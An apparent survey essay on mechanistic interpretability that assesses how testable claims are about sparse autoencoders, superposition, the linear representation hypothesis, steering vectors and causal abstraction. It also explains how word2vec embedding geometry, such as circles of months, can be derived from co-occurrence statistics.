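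An SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features, even when superposition is certainly present. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A design that keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input recovered 99.9% of the true directions, so the failure is avoidable, but one could not have detected it from the reconstruction score alone.

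Researchers call what an SAE leaves unreconstructed "dark matter". For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708/n^0.317,

where n is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. According to the formula, no SAE of this kind would get below 18.6%, although that floor is an extrapolation.

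Engels and colleagues describe the residual as a combination of features the SAE has not learned, a dense component that a short sum of directions cannot capture, and errors that the SAE itself introduces. Unlearned features are consistent with superposition, because a network may have more features than the SAE has latents. This explanation predicts that larger SAEs should keep reducing the residual. If there is a real floor below which larger SAEs cannot reduce it, missing features cannot be the whole explanation. A large dense component would be an exception to the picture of activations as sparse sums.

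A defender could instead blame the SAE's training. This is reasonable, because the usual sparsity penalty makes latent values too small, and in large SAEs up to 90% of latents can stop firing unless researchers take precautions. But this explanation needs a separate test each time. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on structureless random data for comparison. Doubling the number of latents reduced the error by about 3% on the random data and 16% on activations from the language model GPT-2 small, not counting any error that would remain however many latents were added. More latents therefore capture some real structure, but this result does not identify the source of the remaining error.

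Research on adversarial examples, inputs deliberately changed in small ways to make a network err, has produced conflicting results. In the toy model, vulnerability to these changes more than triples as superposition forms. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that if superposition also causes the vulnerability in real networks, making a network robust should force it to represent fewer features. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that SAEs could reconstruct activations more accurately in more robust versions of an image classifier, and took this as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features from SAE latents and found that it can rise as robustness improves. They proposed that the number rises when the task is easy relative to the network's capacity and falls when it is hard. This proposal fits both results, but it becomes a risky prediction if someone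 measures difficulty and capacity before estimating the number of features.

One prediction for real networks needs less adjustment. Elhage and colleagues expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition than ordinary ones, because each input activates only some of the neurons, which lets the network have many specialised neurons. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

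### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has a neuron available for every feature. Because training starts from random weights, two features may by chance both start out closest to the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, can then keep them there even though other neurons are free. Lecomte and colleagues derived this effect in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

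Changing the width of a toy network would help show whether features share neurons by chance or because there are too few neurons. If each of 100 features is assigned to a neuron independently at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is 4,950 divided by the number of neurons, which is about 50 pairs with 100 neurons, 5 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. If features share neurons only because there are too few, sharing should stop once the network has 100 neurons. Starting weights that keep the features apart should also prevent chance sharing, but not sharing caused by having too few neurons.

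These experiments are hard to carry over to a language model because they need a known number of features. Making a real network wider would not distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that polysemanticity would fall. Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into a larger number with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of connections the same. Polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose. The gain in accuracy suggests that features sharing neurons had reduced it, but accidental sharing can also reduce accuracy. Recovering more features than the layer has dimensions would be much stronger evidence of superposition, because accidental sharing in a layer with ample room could not explain it.

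### What anyone would have expected

In an online exchange about the progress of interpretability, one participant cited strong evidence that meaningful features exist in superposition. Another replied that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that neurons do not each do a single thing and that the model represents more things than it has dimensions. The second participant argued that people would have expected both without looking inside a model, since a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) could hardly work if it represented only one thing per dimension. Interpretability researchers had raised the more surprising idea that single neurons might have single meanings, and that idea had fared badly.

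The first participant largely accepted this and made the narrower claim that features are sparse. As evidence, they said that SAEs give more interpretable directions than principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. They had expected principal components to do better, at least for the most important features. The second participant thought the result was fairly, though not entirely, predictable. They also objected that each SAE latent accounts for a tiny part of what the model does, and that principal component analysis is not meant to divide the activations into so many parts.

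The narrower claim is better evidence because the comparison could have gone the other way. However, it supports sparsity, not the claim that there are more features than dimensions. Even that support is uncertain if people find any rarely active unit easier to describe, a possibility the first participant also raised. Researchers can check this using an SAE whose directions are largely random.

### Untrained networks and frozen directions

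Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations but restricted what the SAEs could learn. In one version they froze the decoder D at its random starting values, and in another they froze the encoder U. In a third, they kept every decoder direction within about 37° of where it started (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). They trained the rest of each SAE normally. Shi and colleagues report the scores.

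| Test | Restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| A language model predicts when a latent fires from its description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The single best latent detects a named concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing latents changes one stated fact but not others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An SAE with mostly random directions can thus be almost as interpretable as one that learned them. The score of 0.90 on the first test is weak evidence that the SAE had found the network's own directions, because such a score was likely either way. The result also suggests that some of the advantage over principal components may come from sparse activity itself. The restricted SAEs were not entirely random, though, because their thresholds and other weights could still adapt to the activations. Full training helped more when five latents were used together to detect a concept, with gaps of 3.0% to 7.9%. On the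 third test, the comparison was informative at only one of three sites, because both kinds of SAE scored close to 0.5 at the other two.

People can also find meaning in random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) gave annotators sets of the sentences that most strongly activated either a single coordinate of the language model BERT or a random direction in its activation space. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. So a convincing description shows that the sentences have something in common, but not that the network has a special direction for it.

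Another control replaces the trained network with one that has random weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on both kinds of network for chess. For classifying board properties with single latents, the best SAEs scored 0.48 on the trained network and 0.11 on the random one. For reconstructing the board from reliable latents, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01. Training clearly mattered here, but linear probes on the trained network scored 0.98 on both tests, so the SAEs missed much of the information the network contained.

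Random networks can still score well when the answer is easy to predict from the input. Probes on the random chess network scored 0.89 for castling rights, which correlate with the move number and the format of the transcript. For language models, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that one common SAE score was higher on a random network than on a trained one. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the probes used to compute that score performed much worse on the random network to begin with.

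Some tests distinguish learned directions from random ones. Makelov and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-2 small works out which person a sentence refers to, and measured whether editing a few latents could change the answer in a specified way. SAEs with frozen random decoders did much worse than fully trained ones. Interpretable latents are therefore better evidence that an SAE found something the network learned when they also allow such edits, or match a known board position, and random baselines do not. Superposition is a further claim about how many such things there are and how their directions overlap.

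### The compressed-computation dispute

A layer may also compute more functions than it has neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a test case in which a network has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features with only 50 neurons. If it computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, its average loss per feature would be 0.083. The trained network's loss was lower, so it appeared to be computing more than 50 functions. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation and suspected it might differ from computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than expected.

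In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues found another source of the advantage. The original network places the 100 features along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and reads them back along the same directions. The directions are not quite at right angles to one another, so each reading contains a trace of the other features, typically about 3% of each one's value. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, carries these traces into the answer. The neurons must therefore produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where x is the list of feature values and M is a table of corrections for the traces.

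If the network was computing 100 ReLUs in superposition, it should still beat the baseline when M is removed. Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, and the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to the baseline. When M's values were random, making them larger improved the loss until their typical size reached about 0.03. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain how the network benefits from M, and Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single training runs. But the two explanations predicted different results, and the experiment favoured the alternative to superposition.

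Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both papers, then helped find a version that does seem to compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With squared error, the network still learned half the features and ignored the rest, although on average only two of the 100 were active at once. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well.

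Compared with squaring, raising errors to the fourth power penalises large errors more heavily relative to small ones. Suppose one network makes no error on half its features and an error of 1 on the others, while a second makes an error of 0.8 on all of them. The first network has the lower average squared error (0.50 against 0.64), which favours ignoring half the features. With the fourth power, the second network has the lower average (0.41 against 0.50), which favours representing them all.

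Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got a similar solution with every loss exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8, and they also tested how it works. This weakens the objection that they changed the loss until superposition appeared. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. When they moved the activity that one feature produced to another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output was the other feature in every pair they tested. Ignoring half the features would have given a loss 28 times as high. The squared-error result shows that having more sparse features than neurons does not guarantee that training will produce superposition.

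Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that fixes the decoder and the tolerance, which would allow a similar test of a language model. For a layer of 512 neurons, a researcher could list 600 properties of text, none of them a mixture of the others, and label examples of each. Before the experiment, they would choose a linear map followed by a ReLU as the decoder and 0.2 as the tolerance. Superposition would then require the decoder to recover more than 512 of the properties on new text, each with an R² of at least 0.8. An untrained copy of the network should fall well short of that. If the decoder recovered only 300 properties, the claim of superposition would be false for that list, decoder and tolerance. The layer might still hold hundreds of unlisted features, but anyone who claimed this would have to name them and run the test again.

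## How linear-representation claims can be made to fit any result

Superposition presupposes the linear representation hypothesis, since only features stored as directions can have overlapping directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a linear tool such as a probe or an SAE. The name also covers several claims, so evidence for one can seem to support another.

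### Five claims with one name

Victor Veitch, who helped formalise the linear representation hypothesis, distinguishes three meanings of "linear representation" in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* The oldest comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The second is that a linear probe can predict a concept, such as whether the next word will be French. The third is that researchers can change one property of the output without changing others by adding a vector, called a steering vector, to an activation. Veitch points out that these three facts have no obvious connection.

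As Lee and colleagues recount, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, that all of them are.

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Differences between paired words are parallel | New pairs with the same contrast differ in unrelated directions |
| A linear probe can read the concept | On new text, the best linear probe misses an accuracy fixed in advance |
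| Adding a vector changes the concept | The output does not change, or unrelated properties change just as much |
| Some features are directions | No feature of any network passes such tests |
| All features are directions | A network uses one feature that no direction carries |

Researchers have found many features that pass tests for being directions, so finding one that fails does not refute the weak claim that some features are directions. A defender can reply that the feature was not one of the "some".

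### How reading and steering are connected

Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, connected the first three claims using pairs of words that differ in a single concept. A language model's last step gives each possible next token y a score, λ·γ(y), where λ is the vector for the text so far and γ(y) is the token's own vector. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so

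log [P(queen)/P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If γ(female word) − γ(male word) is a multiple of the same direction g for every such pair, the relative probabilities of the two words in each pair depend on the text only through λ·g. This makes g a linear probe for the concept.

A steering vector is a different object from a probe. Suppose λ has two dimensions, the female direction is g = (1, 0) and the French direction is k = (0.6, 0.8). Adding g to λ raises the "female" score by 1, but it also raises the "French" score by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead raises the "female" score by 1 and leaves the "French" score unchanged, so it is the better steering vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) notes that researchers often treat probes and steering vectors as interchangeable because computers store both as lists of the same length.

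Park and colleagues resolve the mismatch by changing how angles are measured. They choose an inner product, a generalised dot product, under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. With that choice, the probe and the steering vector correspond. But the choice is an adjustable assumption. Applying an invertible linear map to all the token vectors and a compensating map to λ leaves the model's predictions unchanged. One such map sends g to (1, 0) and k to (0, 1), which makes the two concepts perpendicular. A map like this exists for any two directions that are not parallel.

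Right angles are therefore evidence only if a rule fixes the inner product before anyone looks at the concepts. Even then, near-right angles are easy to get. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, so they are almost perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues, cited by Yao and colleagues, argued that a standard rescaling of the data can also produce near-right angles, whether or not the model has learned anything about the concepts.

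The formal result applies only to the final layer, while Lee and colleagues find that probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, add that the result needs pairs of single tokens, which many concepts do not have.

The steering claim can also be made too weak. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the formal definition, one condition is that adding the vector makes the attribute more probable. In Meehl's terms, this is only a directional prediction. Requiring unrelated attributes to stay the same rules out far more possible results.

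### Choosing the feature afterwards

In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, the accuracy of linear probes depended heavily on how the feature was defined. Lee and colleagues' probes distinguished black stones from white ones with an accuracy of only 62–75%. When Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead probed for whether a stone belonged to the player about to move, accuracy reached 99%.

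Let m be +1 if the stone belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The stone's colour is then the product m × s, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. If all four combinations of m and s are equally common, no weighted sum of m and s correlates with their product. A network can therefore represent m and s perfectly as directions while a linear probe for colour does badly.

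Here the new definition was a discovery, because 99% accuracy is hard to reach by luck. But someone who kept redefining the feature until a probe succeeded could make the hypothesis fit many networks. Scoring a probe on its training examples would make this trivial. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can usually reproduce any labels, including coin tosses, so only its accuracy on new examples is evidence.

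The result also depends on the test data. GloVe, a set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of analogies like king–queen and below 30% on a larger, more varied one.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim name its model M, layer l, feature f and data D. The feature is linearly represented there if some table W and constants b satisfy

average over D of loss(W h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε,

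where h(x) is the activation for input x and ε is a tolerance. They treat the claim that the model *uses* the representation as separate. To establish it, researchers must change the activation and see the output change accordingly.

This makes each claim refutable but narrow, since success with one feature is little evidence about the next. A rule for when linear representations appear would be riskier. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work Lee and colleagues describe, found that relations such as country to capital have a linear form when the two names often occur together in the training data, while rarer pairings, such as company to chief executive, do not. Researchers can count these co-occurrences before fitting a linear map, so the rule can fail on relations that nobody has yet examined.

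### Smith's case against assuming the strong version

Smith accepted the weak version but argued that researchers often rely on the strong one without testing it. For example, one proposal for making AI safe is to list all of a model's features and check each for danger. The list would cover everything the model computes only if all of its computation is made of these features. The proposal also assumes that people can understand each feature in isolation, but a network could compute entirely with directions that mean nothing to us.

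Smith gave several reasons for doubt. A program may keep a counter of how many times it has repeated a step. The counter matters to the computation but does not correspond to any property of the input, so looking at the inputs that activate it would explain little. A list of latents can also grow without improving anyone's understanding. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, while a large SAE learns nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape.

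The most basic objection, which Smith took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without storing it in any particular place. A chess program may choose one move over another because a long search found that it led to better positions on average, even if no part of the program contains a statement of why the move is better. The strong version could therefore be false of some systems, but the example does not show that language models work this way, and Smith doubted that they contain a literal search of this kind.

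In the comments, one reader doubted that existing methods could tell whether the strong version is false or is true but with features people cannot interpret. Another asked what experiment could tell the difference, even in principle. Smith answered that the strong version would be undermined by a structure that clearly has a function in the computation but does not break down into separate directions. Smith also conceded that someone could always rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely.

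A reader then suggested that the nonlinear layers of any transformer were already such structures. Smith replied that, on the toy-model picture, these layers approximately manipulate directions, and the remainder behaves like noise. That reply can be tested by replacing an activation with the sum of its feature directions, which should barely affect the model's output if the reply is right. Smith suggested another test. If a network has a definite set of features, large enough SAEs should settle on it, but Smith knew of no evidence that they do.

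### Sequences stored by size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studies small gated recurrent networks trained to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. This older design reads one symbol at a time and keeps all its memory in a single list of numbers. The lists ranged from 48 to 1,024 numbers, and networks of every size repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

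The researchers tested three hypotheses about how the networks stored the sequence. For each, they learned how to edit the stored sequence to replace some of its symbols, then checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. The table gives the share of successful edits for sequences of different lengths.

| Assumed code | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
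| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same directions at a different size for each position | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Only the size-based code explains the smallest networks. It works rather like decimal notation, where the single number 7.32 can hold the digits 7, 3 and 2 because each position has its own scale. Adding 0.2 changes the second digit from 3 to 5, but reading that digit requires first identifying the 7 and subtracting it, which no linear probe can do.

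Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the strong version, which it is if each feature must have its own subspace. But 7.32 is also a weighted sum of its digits, 1 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.01 × 2, so the code is linear under the definition h = Wf, which places no condition on how features are read back. A defender who switches to that definition after seeing the result keeps the hypothesis only by dropping the claim that features have distinguishable directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by treating linear storage and linear reading as separate assumptions.

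A better amendment would be that networks give features separate subspaces when they have enough room. This fits the table, where edits to separate subspaces succeed as the lists get longer. It also makes the new prediction that a network of 512 numbers should move back towards the code based on size when given much longer sequences. Csordás and colleagues did not test this. Their result also does not show that language models use such codes, because they trained small networks of a different design on an artificial task.

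### Days of the week in a circle

Smith's example of a structure that is not a single direction comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, one group's reconstructions placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and another's did the same for the months.

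A circle needs two dimensions, but so does any pair of unrelated features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be separable in this way, but position on a circle is not, because the horizontal coordinate limits what the vertical one can be.

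They then tested whether models use the circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions correctly, and Llama answered 143 of 144 similar questions about months. When they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average, the answer shifted towards the one for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so having a circle does not mean that a model can calculate with it.

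After this result, many researchers agreed that a feature could have several dimensions and still count as linear, provided it lies in a small subspace. Without further limits, the amended hypothesis would fit every network, because a layer's whole activation could count as one feature. Engels and colleagues avoided this by requiring features to be low-dimensional, irreducible, sparse and nearly perpendicular to one another. They describe their version as stricter than the original. The original already allowed circles, since a two-dimensional feature can always be rewritten as two one-dimensional ones, but it did not specify which directions belong together.

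The amendment also led to new predictions. If the circle is a single feature that represents time, points between two days should represent intermediate times. Engels and colleagues found, as they expected, that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more severely. In Llama 3.1 8B, the time of day moved activations around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving activations halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted, in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

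Gupta and colleagues also tried sentences that were uncertain about the day. If the model represented an even choice between Monday and Wednesday as the average of their directions, the activation would point towards Tuesday. Instead, it usually stayed close to the line for one of the two named days and moved towards the centre. Neither a continuous circle nor a simple weighted sum of days predicts this. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They caution that days come in a fixed set of seven, so a smoothly varying quantity, such as colour, might behave differently.

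*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months by ordinary addition, although turning around the circle would be a natural method. To find the month six months after August, which is month 8, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which showed that a model can read the starting month from the circle but did not show how it does the sum.

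By Lakatos's standard, widening the definition was fruitful at first because it led researchers to find structures they had not been looking for and to make predictions that could fail. The prediction that models use the position on the circle succeeded, but the predictions of continuity and circular arithmetic did badly in later tests. A defender who now kept the circle but dropped everything it was supposed to predict would only be describing where seven points lie. That description can still be relevant to a theory that derives the circle from word statistics, but it explains little about how the model computes.

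### When the map can be anything

If features may have several dimensions, one might go further and allow them to take any form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a drawback of this for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm.

1. Researchers propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable. In one task, the network reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to answer "Juana". The proposed variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.
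2. They train a reversible map that rewrites the network's activation as a new list of numbers, part of which is supposed to hold this variable.
3. They replace that part with its value from a different sentence, map the list back into an activation and let the network finish.
4. They count how often the network's answer matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

If the map can be arbitrarily complex, a high score doesn't show that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few mild conditions, such a map can perfectly match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task. The most important conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that, for every required answer, each layer has some activation that produces it.

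If each input produces a unique activation, the map can identify the input sentence from the activation, calculate the algorithm's variable itself and write it into the new list. After the replacement, the map can produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer, so the map performs all the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to match the names algorithm to language models with random weights, and the score was 100%. They also matched it to trained models that were too small to do the task. On a model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map they tried scored nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps scored close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

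The linear representation hypothesis therefore has a second use, which is to restrict the map used to match a network to an algorithm. If any map is allowed, a match is certain to exist before the experiment begins. If the map must be linear, the match can fail, as it did for untrained networks. Most of the empirical content of "this network implements that algorithm" comes from this restriction.

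Researchers still have to justify restricting the maps to linear ones. Choosing linear maps because they give sensible results would be circular, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no formal argument for preferring them. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Testing on new data helps, because a map that has memorised its training examples should fail on others. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear map on names it had not seen in training, the score was low. Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose taking the restriction from linguistics. For example, linguists wrote a rule of Turkish pronunciation without looking at any network, and researchers can use it to predict how a word's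 ending should change when they switch a particular feature on or off.

### A test of steering vectors

In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026), Shukla tried to make the hypothesis refutable for steering. Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector for a concept encodes that concept, breaking the vector down with an SAE should reveal the SAE's latent for the same concept. The test covered 950 concepts, four ways of making steering vectors and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The concepts came from a computer-security collection and *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods.

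In each of the 20 combinations of method and layer, the right latent was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, and none of the results was significantly better than chance. If the SAE had 16,384 latents, a common size, a random ranking would put the right one in the top 20 about 0.12% of the time. That is about one concept out of 950, compared with about four at 0.4%. Some methods produced vectors that resembled certain latents, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. The vectors that changed the model's behaviour most were nearly perpendicular to the latents for their own concepts.

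The failure counts against the combined claim that a concept has one direction, that the SAE has found it, and that steering works by adding it. It does not refute the claim that steering changes behaviour, since the vectors did change it, or the claims about linear probes and parallel word pairs, or the weak version. Even the strong version could still be true, because the model might store every concept as a direction and the SAE might have missed those directions.

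The SAE is therefore the obvious auxiliary assumption for a defender to blame. *AxBench* took its concepts from descriptions that language models had written for SAE latents, so each concept had a designated latent. But a description can be wrong, and a latent can match its description without being the direction the model uses. This excuse has some independent support, since *AxBench* found that simple methods steer models better than SAEs do.

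A defender can also question whether the vectors should be expected to match. In the earlier example with g and k, the vector that raised only the "female" score was not parallel to the female direction. But their cosine similarity was still 0.8, so this effect alone would not explain nearly perpendicular vectors.

To find out whether the SAE is at fault, researchers could train a small model in which they know the direction of each concept, then run the same test on it. If the test found the known directions, it would be harder to blame the SAE. If it missed them, Shukla's result would be weak evidence about how Gemma stores concepts.

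## Deriving the geometry of representations from the training data

Researchers usually have to look inside a trained network to find a feature's direction. For one simple kind of language model, they can instead calculate the directions from the training text before training begins. The calculation also predicts the angles between particular words' vectors and the order in which the model will learn the directions, so experiments could prove it wrong in many ways.

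### From word counts to word vectors

The model is word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a single vector, or embedding, regardless of the sentence it appears in. Training pulls together the vectors of words that often appear near each other and pushes apart the vectors of randomly paired words.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what such a model learns. They start with P_i, the frequency of word i, and P_ij, the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. From these they build a table with the entries

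M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

An entry is 0 if the two words appear together as often as they would by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do.

They then simplify word2vec's loss and adjust how much each pair of words counts, so that training minimises the total squared difference between w_i·w_j and M_ij. Their experiments represented 10,000 words in only 200 dimensions, so the vectors had to overlap, as they do in superposition, but here the theory specifies how much each pair should overlap.

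With 200 dimensions the match cannot be exact. The best approximation uses the table's 200 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector v has one number per word, and multiplying it by the table M only rescales it, so Mv = λv. The eigenvalue λ measures how much of the table the eigenvector accounts for. The k-th coordinate of word i is √λ_k times the word's number in the k-th eigenvector.

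If the vectors start out very small, training learns these patterns one at a time. The variance of the embeddings along pattern k rises from a small starting value s² to λ_k in a time of about

τ_k = (1/λ_k) ln(λ_k/s²).

With s² = 0.0001, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 10 takes 1.15 units of time, and one with an eigenvalue of 5 takes 2.16.

To check the theory, Karkada and colleagues trained models on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and compared them with vectors calculated directly from tables of word counts.

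| Source of the vectors | Analogies completed | Correlation with human ratings of similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word2vec training | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Training with the simplified loss | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Calculated from M | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Calculated from log(P_ij/P_i P_j) | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The last row shows that the choice of table matters. Researchers had known since 2014 that word2vec would reproduce the logarithmic table if it had unlimited dimensions. But the logarithm is minus infinity for pairs of words that never appear together, so a 200-dimensional approximation uses most of its capacity to fit those pairs.

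Two sets of vectors can get similar scores while using different directions, so the researchers also compared the directions. In both trained models, the first three correspond to people's names, government and geography, and directions for topics such as warfare also match. By the 100th direction, the nearest words in the two models have nothing obvious in common. The theory therefore describes the strongest directions best. These directions also matter for analogies. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada et al., 2025) reports that the king–queen pattern already appears in the leading eigenvectors of a closely related table.

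### From the calendar to a circle

Finding the eigenvectors usually takes a computer, but *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) identified a case that can be solved by hand. Suppose the strength of the association between two months in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, counting December and January as neighbours. Six values, one for each distance from one month to six, then cover all 66 pairs of different months.

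Take some invented values: 1 for a month with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring months, 0.3 for months two apart, 0.1 for months three apart and 0 beyond that. Now give each month a number from a cosine wave that completes one cycle a year. January gets 1, February and December 0.87, March and November 0.5, and April and October 0. Multiplying the table by this pattern gives, for January,

1 × 1 + 0.6 × (0.87 + 0.87) + 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 0.1 × (0 + 0) = 2.34.

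For April, the months before and after cancel out, and the result is 0. Every month's result is 2.34 times its original number, because cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b. The wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.34. A sine wave, the same wave shifted by three months, has the same eigenvalue. If we use the two waves as coordinates, the months form a circle in calendar order, 30° apart.

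Waves with more cycles per year are also eigenvectors. Mathematicians call all of these waves Fourier modes.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Share of the variation among months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 52% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.26 | 6% |
| 6 | 0.20 | 2% |

The two-cycle waves place neighbouring months 60° apart, so January and July share the same point. Adding one of these waves to the circle as a third coordinate bends it into a saddle, a shape researchers had already seen in language models.

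The symmetry guarantees that the eigenvectors are waves, but the values in the table determine which wave is strongest. If months six apart had a value of 0.7 instead of 0, the two-cycle waves would have an eigenvalue of 1.80 and the one-cycle waves 1.64. The most prominent plane would then place January and July at the same point. The familiar circle appears because nearby months are the most strongly associated, which anyone can check in the text before looking at a model.

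*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) measured how well this works on 17 million words of Wikipedia. Replacing each pair's value with the average for its distance preserved 87% of the variation in the table. Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart in the first plane and 66° in the second, close to the predicted 30° and 60°. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the months' labels.

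However, both 2026 papers calculated their word vectors from M rather than training them. If the table is symmetric, the circle follows mathematically, so these results mainly show that the text has the required symmetry. The evidence that training produces such vectors comes from the 2025 comparison with word2vec.

### Tests in large language models

The derivation does not cover large language models, which have many layers and adjust a word's representation to its context. Karkada and colleagues tested its predictions on one such model, Gemma 2 2B, by giving it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recording its activations. The activations for the months formed a circle. Those for the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve with ripples, as the theory predicts for a sequence that does not wrap around. The strongest components for US states varied gradually across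 the map.

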